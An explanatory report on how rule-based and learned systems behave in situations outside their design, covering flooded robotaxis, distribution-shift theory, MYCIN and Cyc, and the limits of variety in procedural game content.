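# How rule-based and learned systems behave in situations they were not designed for

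## What it means for a situation to fall outside a system's design

A situation is outside an automated system's design when the system's rules, stated conditions of use or training data do not cover it. Engineers build every such system for some range of situations. For a rule-based system, people set that range by writing down conditions and the action that goes with each. For a learned model, they supply examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its responses match them. Many products combine the two methods. When people use the finished system, situations outside its intended range also arise.

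Heavy rain flooded parts of Los Angeles in February 2026, and a bystander on Melrose Place in West Hollywood filmed a cooler-sized delivery robot struggling through the water and trying to get up the kerb. It eventually backed up and reached the pavement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026). Its maker, Coco Robotics, described it as "weather proof". The article does not explain what made the software reverse the robot, so the two robots described next are imaginary.

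Suppose a rule-based robot has three rules: stop if something solid stands within a metre, take a ramp if the map shows one, and otherwise go forward. The program has no condition or variable for water. A sheet of water does not register as a solid object, so the third rule applies and the robot drives in. This behaviour follows from the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the system does not represent counts as false or impossible. The assumption is safe for a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run, but not for a street, which may contain things the program does not represent.

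Now suppose the robot uses a learned model that turns camera images into steering commands and was fitted to recordings of many thousands of trips. The range and frequency of cases in those recordings are the model's training distribution. If nearly all the trips were dry, the recordings contained almost nothing that showed how to steer when brown water is level with the kerb. The model still produces a steering command, because it computes one for any image, and the command depends on whatever features the image of the flood happens to share with the recorded images. A difference between the cases met in use and those in the training distribution is called a distribution shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example, in which a spam filter that learned from an office mailbox treats its owner's private mail as spam.

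An inspector could read the first robot's program and see which condition is missing, but the second robot has no written conditions to check. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) makes the same contrast with automatic braking. In conventional software, the designer decides the response beforehand and others can review it, whereas a learned system determines its response during use, after testing has ended.

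Conditions of use are a third boundary, which an operator can change within a day. On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo car without passengers encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), records that the company changed the "approved scope of operation" the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions that made a flooded, higher-speed road more likely. The filing calls this an interim remedy. The change put some roads outside the design in some weather, without requiring any improvement in how the cars handled water.

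Flooding is foreseeable, but in an open-ended situation nobody can list every possible event or action in advance, so nobody can make the rules or the recordings complete. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) concludes that if someone can generate a set of worlds by applying an enumerable set of changes, those worlds together form a closed world, however long the list of changes. A test that takes its surprises from a catalogue therefore measures performance on that catalogue. This is a point about definitions, and catalogues are still useful, because there is little reason to trust a robot with unlisted surprises if it fails on most of the listed ones.

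"Novelty" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON on systems that adapt to surprises. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting on an environment and reading the results. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines novelty for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions using a written description of objects, facts and permitted operations. For these programs, novelty consists of objects, facts or operations missing from the description. The program can still produce a plan that is valid under the description, but the plan fails when executed. In both definitions, novelty is a change that breaks an assumption the system normally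 relies on to succeed.

### Four ways of being outside

The simplest case is an unfamiliar input, where the sensors deliver something that the system's rules or training data don't cover, such as water up to the kerb, a strong accent, or a noisy camera image. Adding training examples or another rule may help.

A situation can also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. The robot may have dealt with puddles, blocked ramps and oncoming wheelchairs hundreds of times each, but never with all of them at one corner. More data cannot cover every combination, because thirty features that are each either present or absent can combine in 2³⁰ ways, more than a billion. A rule-based robot has an equivalent problem when two rules that are each sensible alone require incompatible actions, such as waiting for the wheelchair to pass while keeping the driveway clear.

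When a rule of the environment changes, the inputs may look the same as before. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules and payoffs of two games while keeping the players' strategies fixed. One change they describe makes a straight beat a flush in poker. The deck still has the same 52 cards, and a fixed strategy keeps betting heavily on a flush, however accurately it reads the cards.

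A situation can fall outside a system's design because it involves a goal or an action that nobody provided for. Redko and colleagues illustrate a change of task with a spam filter that can become useless once its owner wants to find hoaxes, even though the mail and the mailbox stay the same. The system may also lack an action it needs. The stranded robot, for example, has no command for asking a passer-by to lift it onto the pavement. Other agents may also act in ways the design did not cover. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reproduces a SAIL-ON working group's hierarchy of novelties, which has separate levels for new behaviour by other agents, new objectives of other agents, and events that no agent caused on purpose.

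Real incidents rarely fit only one category. A flood changes how the street looks, hides a familiar kerb and alters how the wheels grip. The categories are still useful because a fix for one kind of problem may not help with another.

### Why a low error in testing guarantees nothing elsewhere

The theory of machine learning puts the problem in a few lines. Let x be an input, y the right response, h the model and ℓ(h(x), y) the loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of h under a distribution D is the average loss over cases from D:

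R_D(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed according to D.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution the system encounters in use. Developers usually test a model h on held-out data, which estimates R_P(h), its expected loss on P. The people who rely on the system are affected by R_Q(h), its expected loss on Q.

The definition does not tie R_P to R_Q. If A is a set of inputs that never occur under P, two models that agree everywhere outside A have the same R_P, whatever each does inside A. If all inputs under Q lie in A, one model can have an error of 0 under Q and the other an error of 1, and no amount of data from P can distinguish them. A change in the rule that determines the right answers can be even worse. If the inputs stay the same but the right answers are swapped in a task with two possible answers, then R_Q(h) = 1 − R_P(h), so the best model under P becomes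 the worst under Q.

The same problem can arise with cases that do occur in training but are rare. Suppose flooded streets make up one picture in 10,000 under P and one in five on the day of a storm. A model that is wrong on every flooded street and on 0.1% of the others has an error of about 0.11% under P, which looks excellent. On the day of the storm, its error is about 20%.

Inferring the error rate under Q from the error rate under P requires an assumption about how P and Q are related. A simple one is that the right answers stay the same and no case is more than M times as frequent under Q as under P. Then R_Q(h) ≤ M · R_P(h). In the storm example, M is 2,000 and the bound is about 2.2. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is true but gives no information about the error rate under Q.

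Redko and colleagues set out a better-known result, due to Shai Ben-David and co-authors, for problems with two classes. Without the terms that account for finite samples, it reads:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The term ½ d(P, Q) is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Engineers can estimate it from inputs alone, such as unlabeled footage of flooded streets. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of R_P and R_Q that any single model in the family can reach. Computing it requires right answers from Q, which are usually missing. The guarantee therefore assumes that λ is small, meaning that a single model could handle both the dry street and the flooded one. If no such model exists, making the two sets of inputs look more alike may not help.

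Other assumptions can also link a system's error in training to its error in a new setting. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that the error in the new setting can be bounded only with restrictions on how the two distributions differ. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes several such restrictions. One is that the probability of each answer, given the input, is the same in both settings. Another is that errors are rare on new inputs about which the training data are uninformative, which comes close to assuming what the bound was meant to prove.

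Performance is not guaranteed outside a system's design, but it does not necessarily collapse there. Brittleness means a sudden, steep loss of performance just outside the design, and its opposite is gradual decline. Lohn tested which of these image classifiers show by applying ten kinds of damage (such as blur, noise, darkening and patches covering part of the picture) at ten strengths to a thousand photographs. Five neural networks then classified them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though some curves were steeper. Under one kind of blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Published figures for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, also suggest decline without collapse. It got about 5% of words wrong on clear readings and 23% with Indian accents, compared with 6% and 22% for human listeners. The gap was wider in simulated noise,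 at 43% against 31%.

These are old models, and the speech system's training data may have included similar accents and noise. The bigger limitation is that every test on the photographs varied something that comes in degrees, such as blur, so a photograph could be slightly outside the design. A rule change often doesn't come in degrees, since a straight either beats a flush or does not. The gradual decline under blur is therefore weak evidence about how systems behave in other kinds of situations outside their design.

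### Novel for which system?

The same change can make one strategy fail without affecting another. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a language model works on a computer by typing commands. In its example, an agent writes its output to a folder named /workspace, assuming without having been told that the folder accepts new files. If the folder is made read-only, that strategy fails. A strategy that completes the same task without writing there still works, because it does not depend on that assumption.

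The formal definition of a novelty starts with one successful run τ in an environment E and the assumptions about E on which that run's success depends. A novelty is a change to E that makes one of those assumptions false while the instruction and the test of success stay the same. Because the assumptions come from the run, one cannot apply the definition by inspecting the environment alone.

Boult and colleagues found a less obvious instance in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their controller simulated both pushes before choosing one, using fixed values for gravity, pole length and other properties. They then changed gravity, the pole length or the strength of the push without updating the controller's values. This made the simulations wrong, but within wide limits the controller balanced the pole as well as before,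 presumably because it usually still chose the better push. A steady sideways force on the cart, however, directly affects which push is better, and performance fell as that force grew.

Regret, the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action, distinguishes the two outcomes. The altered push and the sideways force both caused prediction errors, but only the sideways force caused regret that a better-informed controller could have avoided. An alarm that responded only to prediction error would have gone off in both cases. Calling a situation "novel" is therefore incomplete without naming a system and a task, and a system's success on a "novel" test may only mean that the change did not affect the system's assumptions.

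### Visible and silent failure

A system outside its design may fail visibly, by stopping, refusing or reporting an error, or silently, by giving a wrong answer that looks like any other. Rule-based and learned systems can both fail in either way. A rule-based program that halts when no rule matches fails visibly, while one with a catch-all "otherwise" rule fails silently. Designers of expert systems, which apply specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, faced this choice early. An ordinary image classifier has to pick one of its categories, so it may fail silently by labeling a flooded street "road" with high confidence, unless engineers add a score that flags unfamiliar inputs.

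Boult and colleagues use the term "ignored novelty" for something new that the system classifies as one of its ordinary internal states. A system can ignore novelty without failing. The CartPole controller ignored the change in gravity and performed no worse as a result. A silent failure requires both a missed change and a worse result.

A system can also notice a hazard and still respond wrongly. In Waymo's April flooding incident, according to NHTSA's record, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A bystander would have seen a car driving normally, if slowly, towards the water. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company suspended service in those cities the following month after its cars again drove on flooded roads, and that footage from Atlanta showed one in water almost up to its headlights.

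The failures in San Francisco in November 2026 were visible. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that another car idled in the middle of a road and instructed its rider to stay inside, and that the company paused its service in the city. Neither report establishes whether the cars' behavior was an overcorrection after the spring.

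Visible failure is usually the better kind, because people can respond to it. But the system still needs an acceptable fallback, which is whatever it does once it detects that it cannot continue normally. On Oak Street, the fallback kept the car out of the water but held up everyone behind it. At speed, there may be no fallback. Lohn points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger and has to swerve or hold its course, however unfamiliar the scene.

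## How fixed rules act when none fits or the wrong one does

A rule-based program keeps a store of facts alongside its rules and runs in a cycle. It compares the rules' conditions with the facts, selects one of the rules whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action. It then starts again, because the action may have changed the facts.

Suppose the imaginary delivery robot has stored two facts, "solid object at 0.8 metres" and "ramp on the map". Its stop rule and its ramp rule both match. If the rule higher on the list takes priority, and the stop rule is higher, the robot stops. When the object moves away, the sensors update the first fact, only the ramp rule matches, and the robot takes the ramp. Other authors give priority to the rule with the most detailed condition, or to the one that matches the newest fact.

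MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, used backward chaining, meaning it worked from a goal back to the facts. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces this process from a "goal rule", which requires that the patient have an organism in need of treatment. To test that condition, the program looks up the rules that could establish it, one of which requires the organism to be associated with significant disease. It then looks up the rules for significance, one of which states that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule infers where a sample came from, so the program prompts the physician for the site. It uses the answer to evaluate the rule about sterile sites, then uses that result to evaluate the earlier rules. If the physician answers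 "unknown", the program skips the rules that depend on the answer.

MYCIN also tried every rule relevant to its current goal instead of stopping at one match. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, describes this as a cautious strategy suited to medicine. Several rules could then support the same conclusion with different strengths, so the program needed a way to combine them.

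### Certainty factors

MYCIN attached a certainty factor, from −1 (ruled out) to +1 (known to be true), to each conclusion, and its rules had factors too. If a bacterium reacted to a stain in a particular way, was rod-shaped and grew in oxygen, one rule gave 0.8 to the conclusion that it belonged to a certain family. In Shortliffe's example, those three conditions have certainties of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The program takes the lowest, 0.6, as its certainty that all three hold, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion.

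When two rules support the same conclusion, the second factor closes part of the gap that the first left open. Support of 0.6 and 0.5 combines to

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The builders describe a positive factor as an approximation to (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)), where P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) its probability after. This is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. The first rule leaves 40% of the original doubt and the second leaves half of that, so 20% remains and the combined factor is 0.8. This assumes that the second piece of evidence is as informative after the first as it would have been alone. If both rules respond to the same fact, the program counts that fact twice. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 each would combine to 0.97, and the retrospective acknowledges that many small pieces of evidence can push every hypothesis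 close to 1.

MYCIN chose its hypotheses about the cause from a fixed list of 120 organisms, with no entry for an organism missing from the list. A certainty factor of 0.8 for streptococcus also did not leave 0.2 for some other organism, because the factor for "not streptococcus" was −0.8. MYCIN therefore had no number for the possibility that the cause was outside the list. Zero could not serve, because it resulted both from a lack of evidence and from evidence for and against that cancelled out.

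*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the builders began with probability theory and gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation of their numbers. Probabilities would have allowed an entry for "anything else", but someone would still have had to decide which findings counted as evidence for it. The problem extended beyond one program, because certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

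### Missing rules, misleading matches and conflicts

Some gaps in the rules show up as soon as the user types something. MYCIN compared each answer with the ones it expected, then with synonyms, then with likely misspellings. If nothing matched, it displayed sample answers and repeated the question. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) reports that Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and that the program replied "unrecognized response" to new bacteria. This failure is visible and fairly harmless, because the physician learns that the program cannot help with that organism.

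A gap in MYCIN's list of organisms is harder to see if the physician does not know the organism and enters only symptoms and laboratory findings. The program may recognise all of these even when the true cause is not on the list, and some may still match rules about listed organisms. According to the retrospective, a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease. Partly for that reason, MYCIN treated a condition as unmet unless its certainty exceeded 0.2. With this threshold MYCIN asked fewer questions, but it also treated a hypothesis that no rule addressed the same as one that the evidence failed to support. This is the closed-world assumption applied to a single condition. A patient with an unlisted infection could therefore receive an ordinary-looking recommendation for a listed one.

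A rule can also match for the wrong reason. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, repeat an example from Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha in which a program approves a car loan for an applicant who reported being 18 and having worked twenty years in the same job. Long employment is usually a good sign, and the program has no rule that compares it with age. The applicant had probably mistyped a number. One more rule would catch this contradiction, but the bank would need another rule for every other contradiction an application might contain.

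In the other illustration, someone uses a skin-disease program to examine a 1969 Chevrolet. The user reports reddish-brown spots, no more frequent on the "trunk" than elsewhere, and the program diagnoses measles. None of its questions check whether the patient is a person. Nobody would enter a car by accident, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary use.

McCarthy similarly tricked MYCIN by entering amniotic fluid as the source of a male patient's sample, which the program accepted. MYCIN had a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but its builders had added it to keep the program from asking pointless questions, and the program did not use it to check where samples came from. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the lecture, McCarthy attributes such lapses to the fact that rules of this kind contain a fact only as part of a particular procedure. People who know that colliding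 objects often make a noise can use that knowledge to make a noise, avoid one or explain one, but a program may need a separate rule for each use.

In his best-known example, a physician tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the course ended, because the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic works. MYCIN represented bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not death, and it did not predict the effects of a treatment. The rule matched a real infection and named a suitable drug, but it relied on the assumption, true of many infections, that choosing the drug is the main decision. Cholera in the gut was also outside the program's stated field of blood infections and meningitis,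 and the program gave no warning.

The physicians who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatments, but the program contained their conclusions without the reasoning behind them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes the same point about rules that link findings to hypotheses, which are justified by underlying models of disease that the rules leave out. A program without those models cannot check whether the reason for a rule still applies.

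Two matching rules may also conflict. A program that selects one rule per cycle follows the priority order its author set, whether or not that order suits the case. MYCIN combined the evidence for and against a hypothesis into a certainty factor, so strong findings on both sides could leave the factor near 0, the same as for a hypothesis with no evidence. A physician would want to distinguish these cases, since conflicting results may be a reason to repeat a test, while missing results may be a reason to order one. Some conflicts arose because the experts who wrote the rules used different concepts. The builders had no tool for reconciling them, so they made one person responsible for keeping the rules consistent.

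### Exceptions and defaults

Even a sensible rule has exceptions that its author did not write down. The delivery robot may take a ramp if the map shows one, unless a bin blocks it, ice covers it, workers have dug it up or the street is under water. No list of exceptions to a rule about the everyday world is ever complete, which researchers call the qualification problem. McCarthy's example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the closing part of his 1984 lecture, is the rule that birds can fly. Penguins, ostriches and birds with certain feathers removed cannot, and people may later find more exceptions, or exceptions to the exceptions.

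Default reasoning lets a program use such a rule without a complete list of exceptions. The program assumes the normal case and withdraws its conclusion if it learns of an exception. People do this constantly. Someone who knows that McCarthy has a car may decide to ask him for a ride, drop the idea when told the car is being repaired, and revive it when told the repair will take half an hour.

In ordinary deduction, adding assumptions never invalidates a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, also assumes that a property is true of as few things as the stated facts allow. For example, one can write that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in this respect, and then assume that as few birds as possible are abnormal. It follows that a bird about which nothing else is known flies. If someone adds that the bird is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal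 in this respect, the conclusion no longer follows, and nobody has to edit the original rule. Such conclusions are conjectures, which more facts may overturn.

McCarthy compares this with a convention of human communication. A customer ordering a bird cage need not say that the bird can fly, but must say that it can't if this matters to the job. If the builder leaves off the top and the customer refuses to pay because the bird might escape, a judge would side with the customer. If the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge would side with the builder, unless the customer had said beforehand that it was a penguin.

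The convention works because the customer knows about the exception and has a reason to mention it. A robot on a street may have nobody to tell it about an exception. If nobody reports the flood and no sensor detects it, a robot that reasons by default will assume that the ramp is usable, just as a robot with a plain rule would. Default reasoning makes it easy to add an exception once somebody has noticed it, but it doesn't detect exceptions.

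### Performance inside the field, and the physician as safeguard

Within its field, MYCIN did well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis with those of nine human prescribers: five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patients. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases, which included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

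| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. In the three cases where MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while many or most evaluators preferred a combination of drugs or a different drug.

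The result supports the claim that a few hundred rules could match specialists on this task, but not that MYCIN was better than the best of them, since it led the top-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation. A bigger limitation for this report is that every case was meningitis, so the test doesn't show how the program behaved outside its field. MYCIN also worked from written summaries, as did all the human prescribers except the treating doctors, so someone had already chosen which facts about each patient to give it.

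The builders never tried MYCIN on hospital wards, and brittleness was only one obstacle. A consultation usually required answers to 50 or 60 typed questions, physicians could not volunteer information, and the computers that ran the program were expensive.

Defenders of such programs argue that a trained user supplies the missing judgement. McCarthy largely accepts this for MYCIN, since a physician would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhoea needs treatment and look elsewhere for advice on it. In the discussion after the lecture, one questioner proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to provide it and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any. He said that chess programs did without it, but that many other programs would be useless without it. Of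 the experts he had consulted about selling MYCIN to doctors, some would have allowed it if someone kept the medical knowledge current, while others thought the program far from usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limitations.

The defence is convincing for mistakes that the user can recognise. But Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to physicians with limited experience of particular infections. Such a physician would notice that a cholera patient needs fluids, but might not notice that the true organism was missing from the program's list, because the physician had turned to the program for that kind of knowledge. According to the retrospective, the builders assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user and knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance.

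### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give programs the general knowledge they lacked. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes what people do when their specialist knowledge fails in an unexpected situation. They fall back first on encyclopedia facts, then on what encyclopedia writers assume readers already know, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They also draw analogies from distant subjects, as when a doctor with no better idea treats a disease as an invading army and tries to contain it. The researchers hypothesized that a program with enough of this knowledge could do the same, and would also become easier to extend, because people could enter new facts as variations on old ones.

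Lenat's team decided to enter Cyc's foundation of common-sense knowledge by hand. Panton and colleagues, who worked at the company developing Cyc, explain that books rarely state what everybody knows, and that a program needs common sense to interpret a book. For example, if police arrest protestors because "they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if it is because "they advocated violence", "they" means the protestors, even though the grammar is the same.

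The team planned a series of ten-year efforts, each requiring 200 to 1,000 person-years of work, to cover first the knowledge base, then language understanding and automated discovery. It expected to need at least a million facts. Its first notation listed the properties of each object but could not state that all mammals have legs, so the team moved to a language based on formal logic. Most entries are either strictly true or true by default, and the program weighs arguments that conflict. Because millions of entries could not all be consistent, the team divided them into contexts that need only be consistent internally. For example, vampires exist in the context of fiction but not in that of the real world.

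By 2006, Cyc could prove that the planet Earth cannot run a marathon, using the more general conclusion that inanimate objects cannot. The project was meant to produce this kind of inference, which applies general knowledge to a question that hardly anyone would think to prepare for. But the developers chose this example, so it does not show how often Cyc copes with situations they did not foresee. Panton and colleagues wrote that work remained after twenty years, and they expected software to stay at the level of "idiots savants" until common sense was fully represented.

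Cyc's approach would help with some of the earlier failures more than others. A program that knew people do not hold jobs before they are born would question the loan application. Panton and colleagues list as common sense the rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. That rule would prevent the measles diagnosis only if the program had been told that its patient was a car, and none of its questions covered this. To handle the cholera case, the program would have to represent fluid loss continuing while the antibiotic works. McCarthy, who also wanted to formalise common sense, said that finding a convenient way to represent simultaneous events was a major unsolved problem.

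Defenders of Cyc can argue that an unfinished foundation doesn't show how well a finished one would work. One objection is that the qualification problem gives no reason to expect that the foundation will ever be finished, since a longer list of facts covers more situations but never all of them. This objection counts more against the hope of eliminating brittleness than against the narrower claim that general knowledge reduces it, which the loan example supports. The argument for entering knowledge by hand is weaker now that language models, which learn from text without a hand-built foundation of common sense, can usually work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the police.

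### What fixed rules still guarantee

A program that follows fixed rules leaves a record of how it reached a decision, and that record is as accurate in an unfamiliar situation as in a familiar one. During a MYCIN consultation, a physician could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, type it again to move up the chain of goals, or type HOW to see the rules that had established a fact. The record did not explain why MYCIN had not considered a hypothesis, so its builders had to add a procedure that searched for rules that might have been relevant. That procedure could find only rules that someone had already written.

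Rules can also provide guarantees, though MYCIN's did not. Its builders state that nobody could prove its conclusions correct, because they came from rules of thumb. But suppose a strict rule lets the delivery robot's motor run only while its sensors report no solid object within a metre. As long as the sensors and the switch work, the motor is off whenever the sensors report such an object, even in a rare situation such as a flooded street. A low error rate on test cases gives no such assurance about a different distribution. Engineers can use strict rules as run-time checks on less predictable systems. But the guarantee extends only as far as its premises. The sensors do not report water as a solid object, so the robot can follow the rule and still drive into the flood.

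Making such a rule more flexible also makes it less dependable. A strict rule's conclusion holds whatever new facts come in, which makes the rule both dependable and rigid. If a bin floats up against the robot in a flood, the strict rule keeps the robot in place while the water rises. An exception for floods would let the robot move away, but whether it stops for a pedestrian would then depend on it correctly judging whether there is a flood.

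## How procedural generation makes variety, and where the variety ends

MYCIN's rules responded to cases that came from outside, but programmers can also write rules that produce the cases. Procedural generation makes content by algorithm from authored parts, parameters and random numbers, and game developers have used it since at least 1980 to build dungeons, landscapes and quests. Everything a generator can produce belongs to one closed world by Boult and colleagues' definition, though that world can seem open-ended because the generator can produce far more than its author could inspect. The practical question is how much of the output a player would recognise as new.

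### Templates and grammars

A template is a text or layout with blanks in it. Suppose a quest template reads "Bring [object] from [dungeon], guarded by [monster], to [person] in [town]", and its author has listed twenty fillers for each blank. For each quest, the program draws one filler at random from each list. One sentence and a hundred short entries can therefore produce 20⁵ = 3.2 million different quests, but in every one the player goes somewhere, gets past something and carries an object back.

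A grammar can vary the structure as well. Its rules replace a symbol with a sequence of other symbols or finished pieces, and the program keeps applying them until only finished pieces remain. One rule might turn "quest" into "get the object, then return". Another might turn "get the object" into either "open a chest" or "find a key, then open a chest", and a third might turn "find a key" into a smaller quest. Because a quest can contain another quest, the number of possible outputs has no limit, but a player will probably recognize the pattern after fetching one key to get another.

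*Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) describes Launchpad, a research program that builds levels for running-and-jumping games using a grammar in two stages. The first stage lays out a rhythm of player actions, such as three short hops. The second replaces each action with a level feature that requires it, such as a gap or a spring, and uses a model of the character's movement to ensure that the player can make every jump.

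The size of the authored pieces matters too. *Understanding Procedural Content Generation* (Smith, 2014) orders them from large chunks that are playable on their own, through templates and small patterns such as a patrolling enemy, down to single tiles. Joining ready-made chunks is one of the fastest methods, but players may start to recognise the large-scale patterns.

### Noise from a seed

The "random" numbers in a game usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Minecraft, a game about exploring and building in a world of blocks, uses a 64-bit seed. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, point out that this allows at most 2⁶⁴ worlds, about 18 quintillion.

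If a program chose the height of every point at random and independently, the landscape would be a field of spikes. Coherent noise, of which Perlin noise is the best-known kind, avoids this. Karth (2019) explains in *Preliminary Poetics of Procedural Generation in Games* that coherent noise gives neighbouring points related values, even though the program can still calculate each point separately.

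A simple version works as follows. The program places posts at regular intervals and derives a height for each from the seed and the post's position. Suppose two posts 100 metres apart get heights of 0.2 and 0.8. At a fraction t of the way between them, the ground has the height

0.2 + 0.6 × (3t² − 2t³),

which is 0.29 after 25 metres, 0.5 after 50 and 0.71 after 75. The program then adds a second layer with closer posts and smaller heights to roughen the slope, and perhaps several more. (Perlin noise stores slopes at the posts instead of heights.) Finally, a table written by the author turns heights into terrain, for example sea below 0.3 and rock above 0.7. The noise decides where the rock goes, but it cannot produce a kind of terrain missing from the table.

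### Placing parts under constraints

In constraint solving, the designer sets rules for a finished level and a program searches for a layout that follows them. Suppose each square of a map can hold sea, beach or grass, and the only rule is that sea never touches grass. Every square starts with all three options. The program picks a square, sets it at random, for example to sea, and removes grass from its neighbours' options. It then sets one of the squares with the fewest options left and updates that square's neighbours. With parts that are harder to fit together, such as roads that have to join at the edges, a square may run out of options, and the program must undo some choices or start again.

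In a row of three squares, 17 of the 27 combinations obey the beach rule. The constraint therefore reduces the number of outputs, but the remaining ones look right. Smith considers it a strength of the method that designers don't have to specify how the search works, but a difficulty that they have to debug many interrelated constraints.

The beach rule also concerns only neighbouring squares. The generator can put treasure on an island with beach all the way round, where the player can't reach it because the game has no boats.

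### Broken outputs and the cost of rejecting them

Designers usually deal with unreachable treasure or exits by testing each generated level and discarding those that fail. To test whether the player can reach the exit, a program marks every square next to the entrance that the player can step onto, then every square the player can step onto from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If the exit is still unmarked, the level fails.

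Generating outputs until one passes a test can take a lot of computing time. If a share p of outputs passes, each success takes 1/p attempts on average. Smith and Whitehead generated 10,000 levels and tested how closely they followed a line drawn by the designer and how well they matched the requested mix of components. About 100 scored well. At that rate, an accepted level takes 100 attempts on average, and a developer who wants to be 99% sure of getting at least one must allow for 459. Adding a second, independent test with the same pass rate would raise the average to 10,000. Running that many attempts is more practical before the game goes on sale than while a player waits.

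Some designers avoid this problem by building the guarantee into the method. *Everything Is Authored* (Pellechi, 2018) gives the example of Spelunky, a cave-exploration game whose levels always run from an entrance at the top to an exit at the bottom. The drawback is that players soon know which way to go.

Contradictory facts are harder to catch than blocked exits. The quest template may produce a quest to deliver a ring to a character who died in an earlier one. A test can reject this quest only if the program records deaths and somebody thought to check for them. As with the bank's loan program, each further contradiction needs its own rule.

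A person can do the testing instead. Kate Compton, a developer and researcher who worked on the game Spore, looked through its generated planets and kept a list of the seeds that gave good ones. *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports that Compton found this faster than writing a proper algorithm. She could reject planets for being unappealing, which is hard to express as a rule, but the number she could approve was limited by how many she had time to look at.

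### How many differences a player notices

Compton also gave the field its best-known warning, the problem of the 10,000 bowls of oatmeal. No two bowls are identical, because the oats lie differently, but this doesn't make any of them interesting. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge, 2025) restates her distinction between two things a generator might achieve. Perceptual differentiation is the feeling that a piece of content is not identical to the last one. Perceptual uniqueness is stronger and requires the piece to have a character of its own.

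The number of possible quests is a poor measure of how much new material the quest template offers a player. After 100 random quests, a player has seen only about 0.003% of the possible quests, but has met on average 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or 19.9, of the twenty fillers in each slot, which is almost everything the author wrote.

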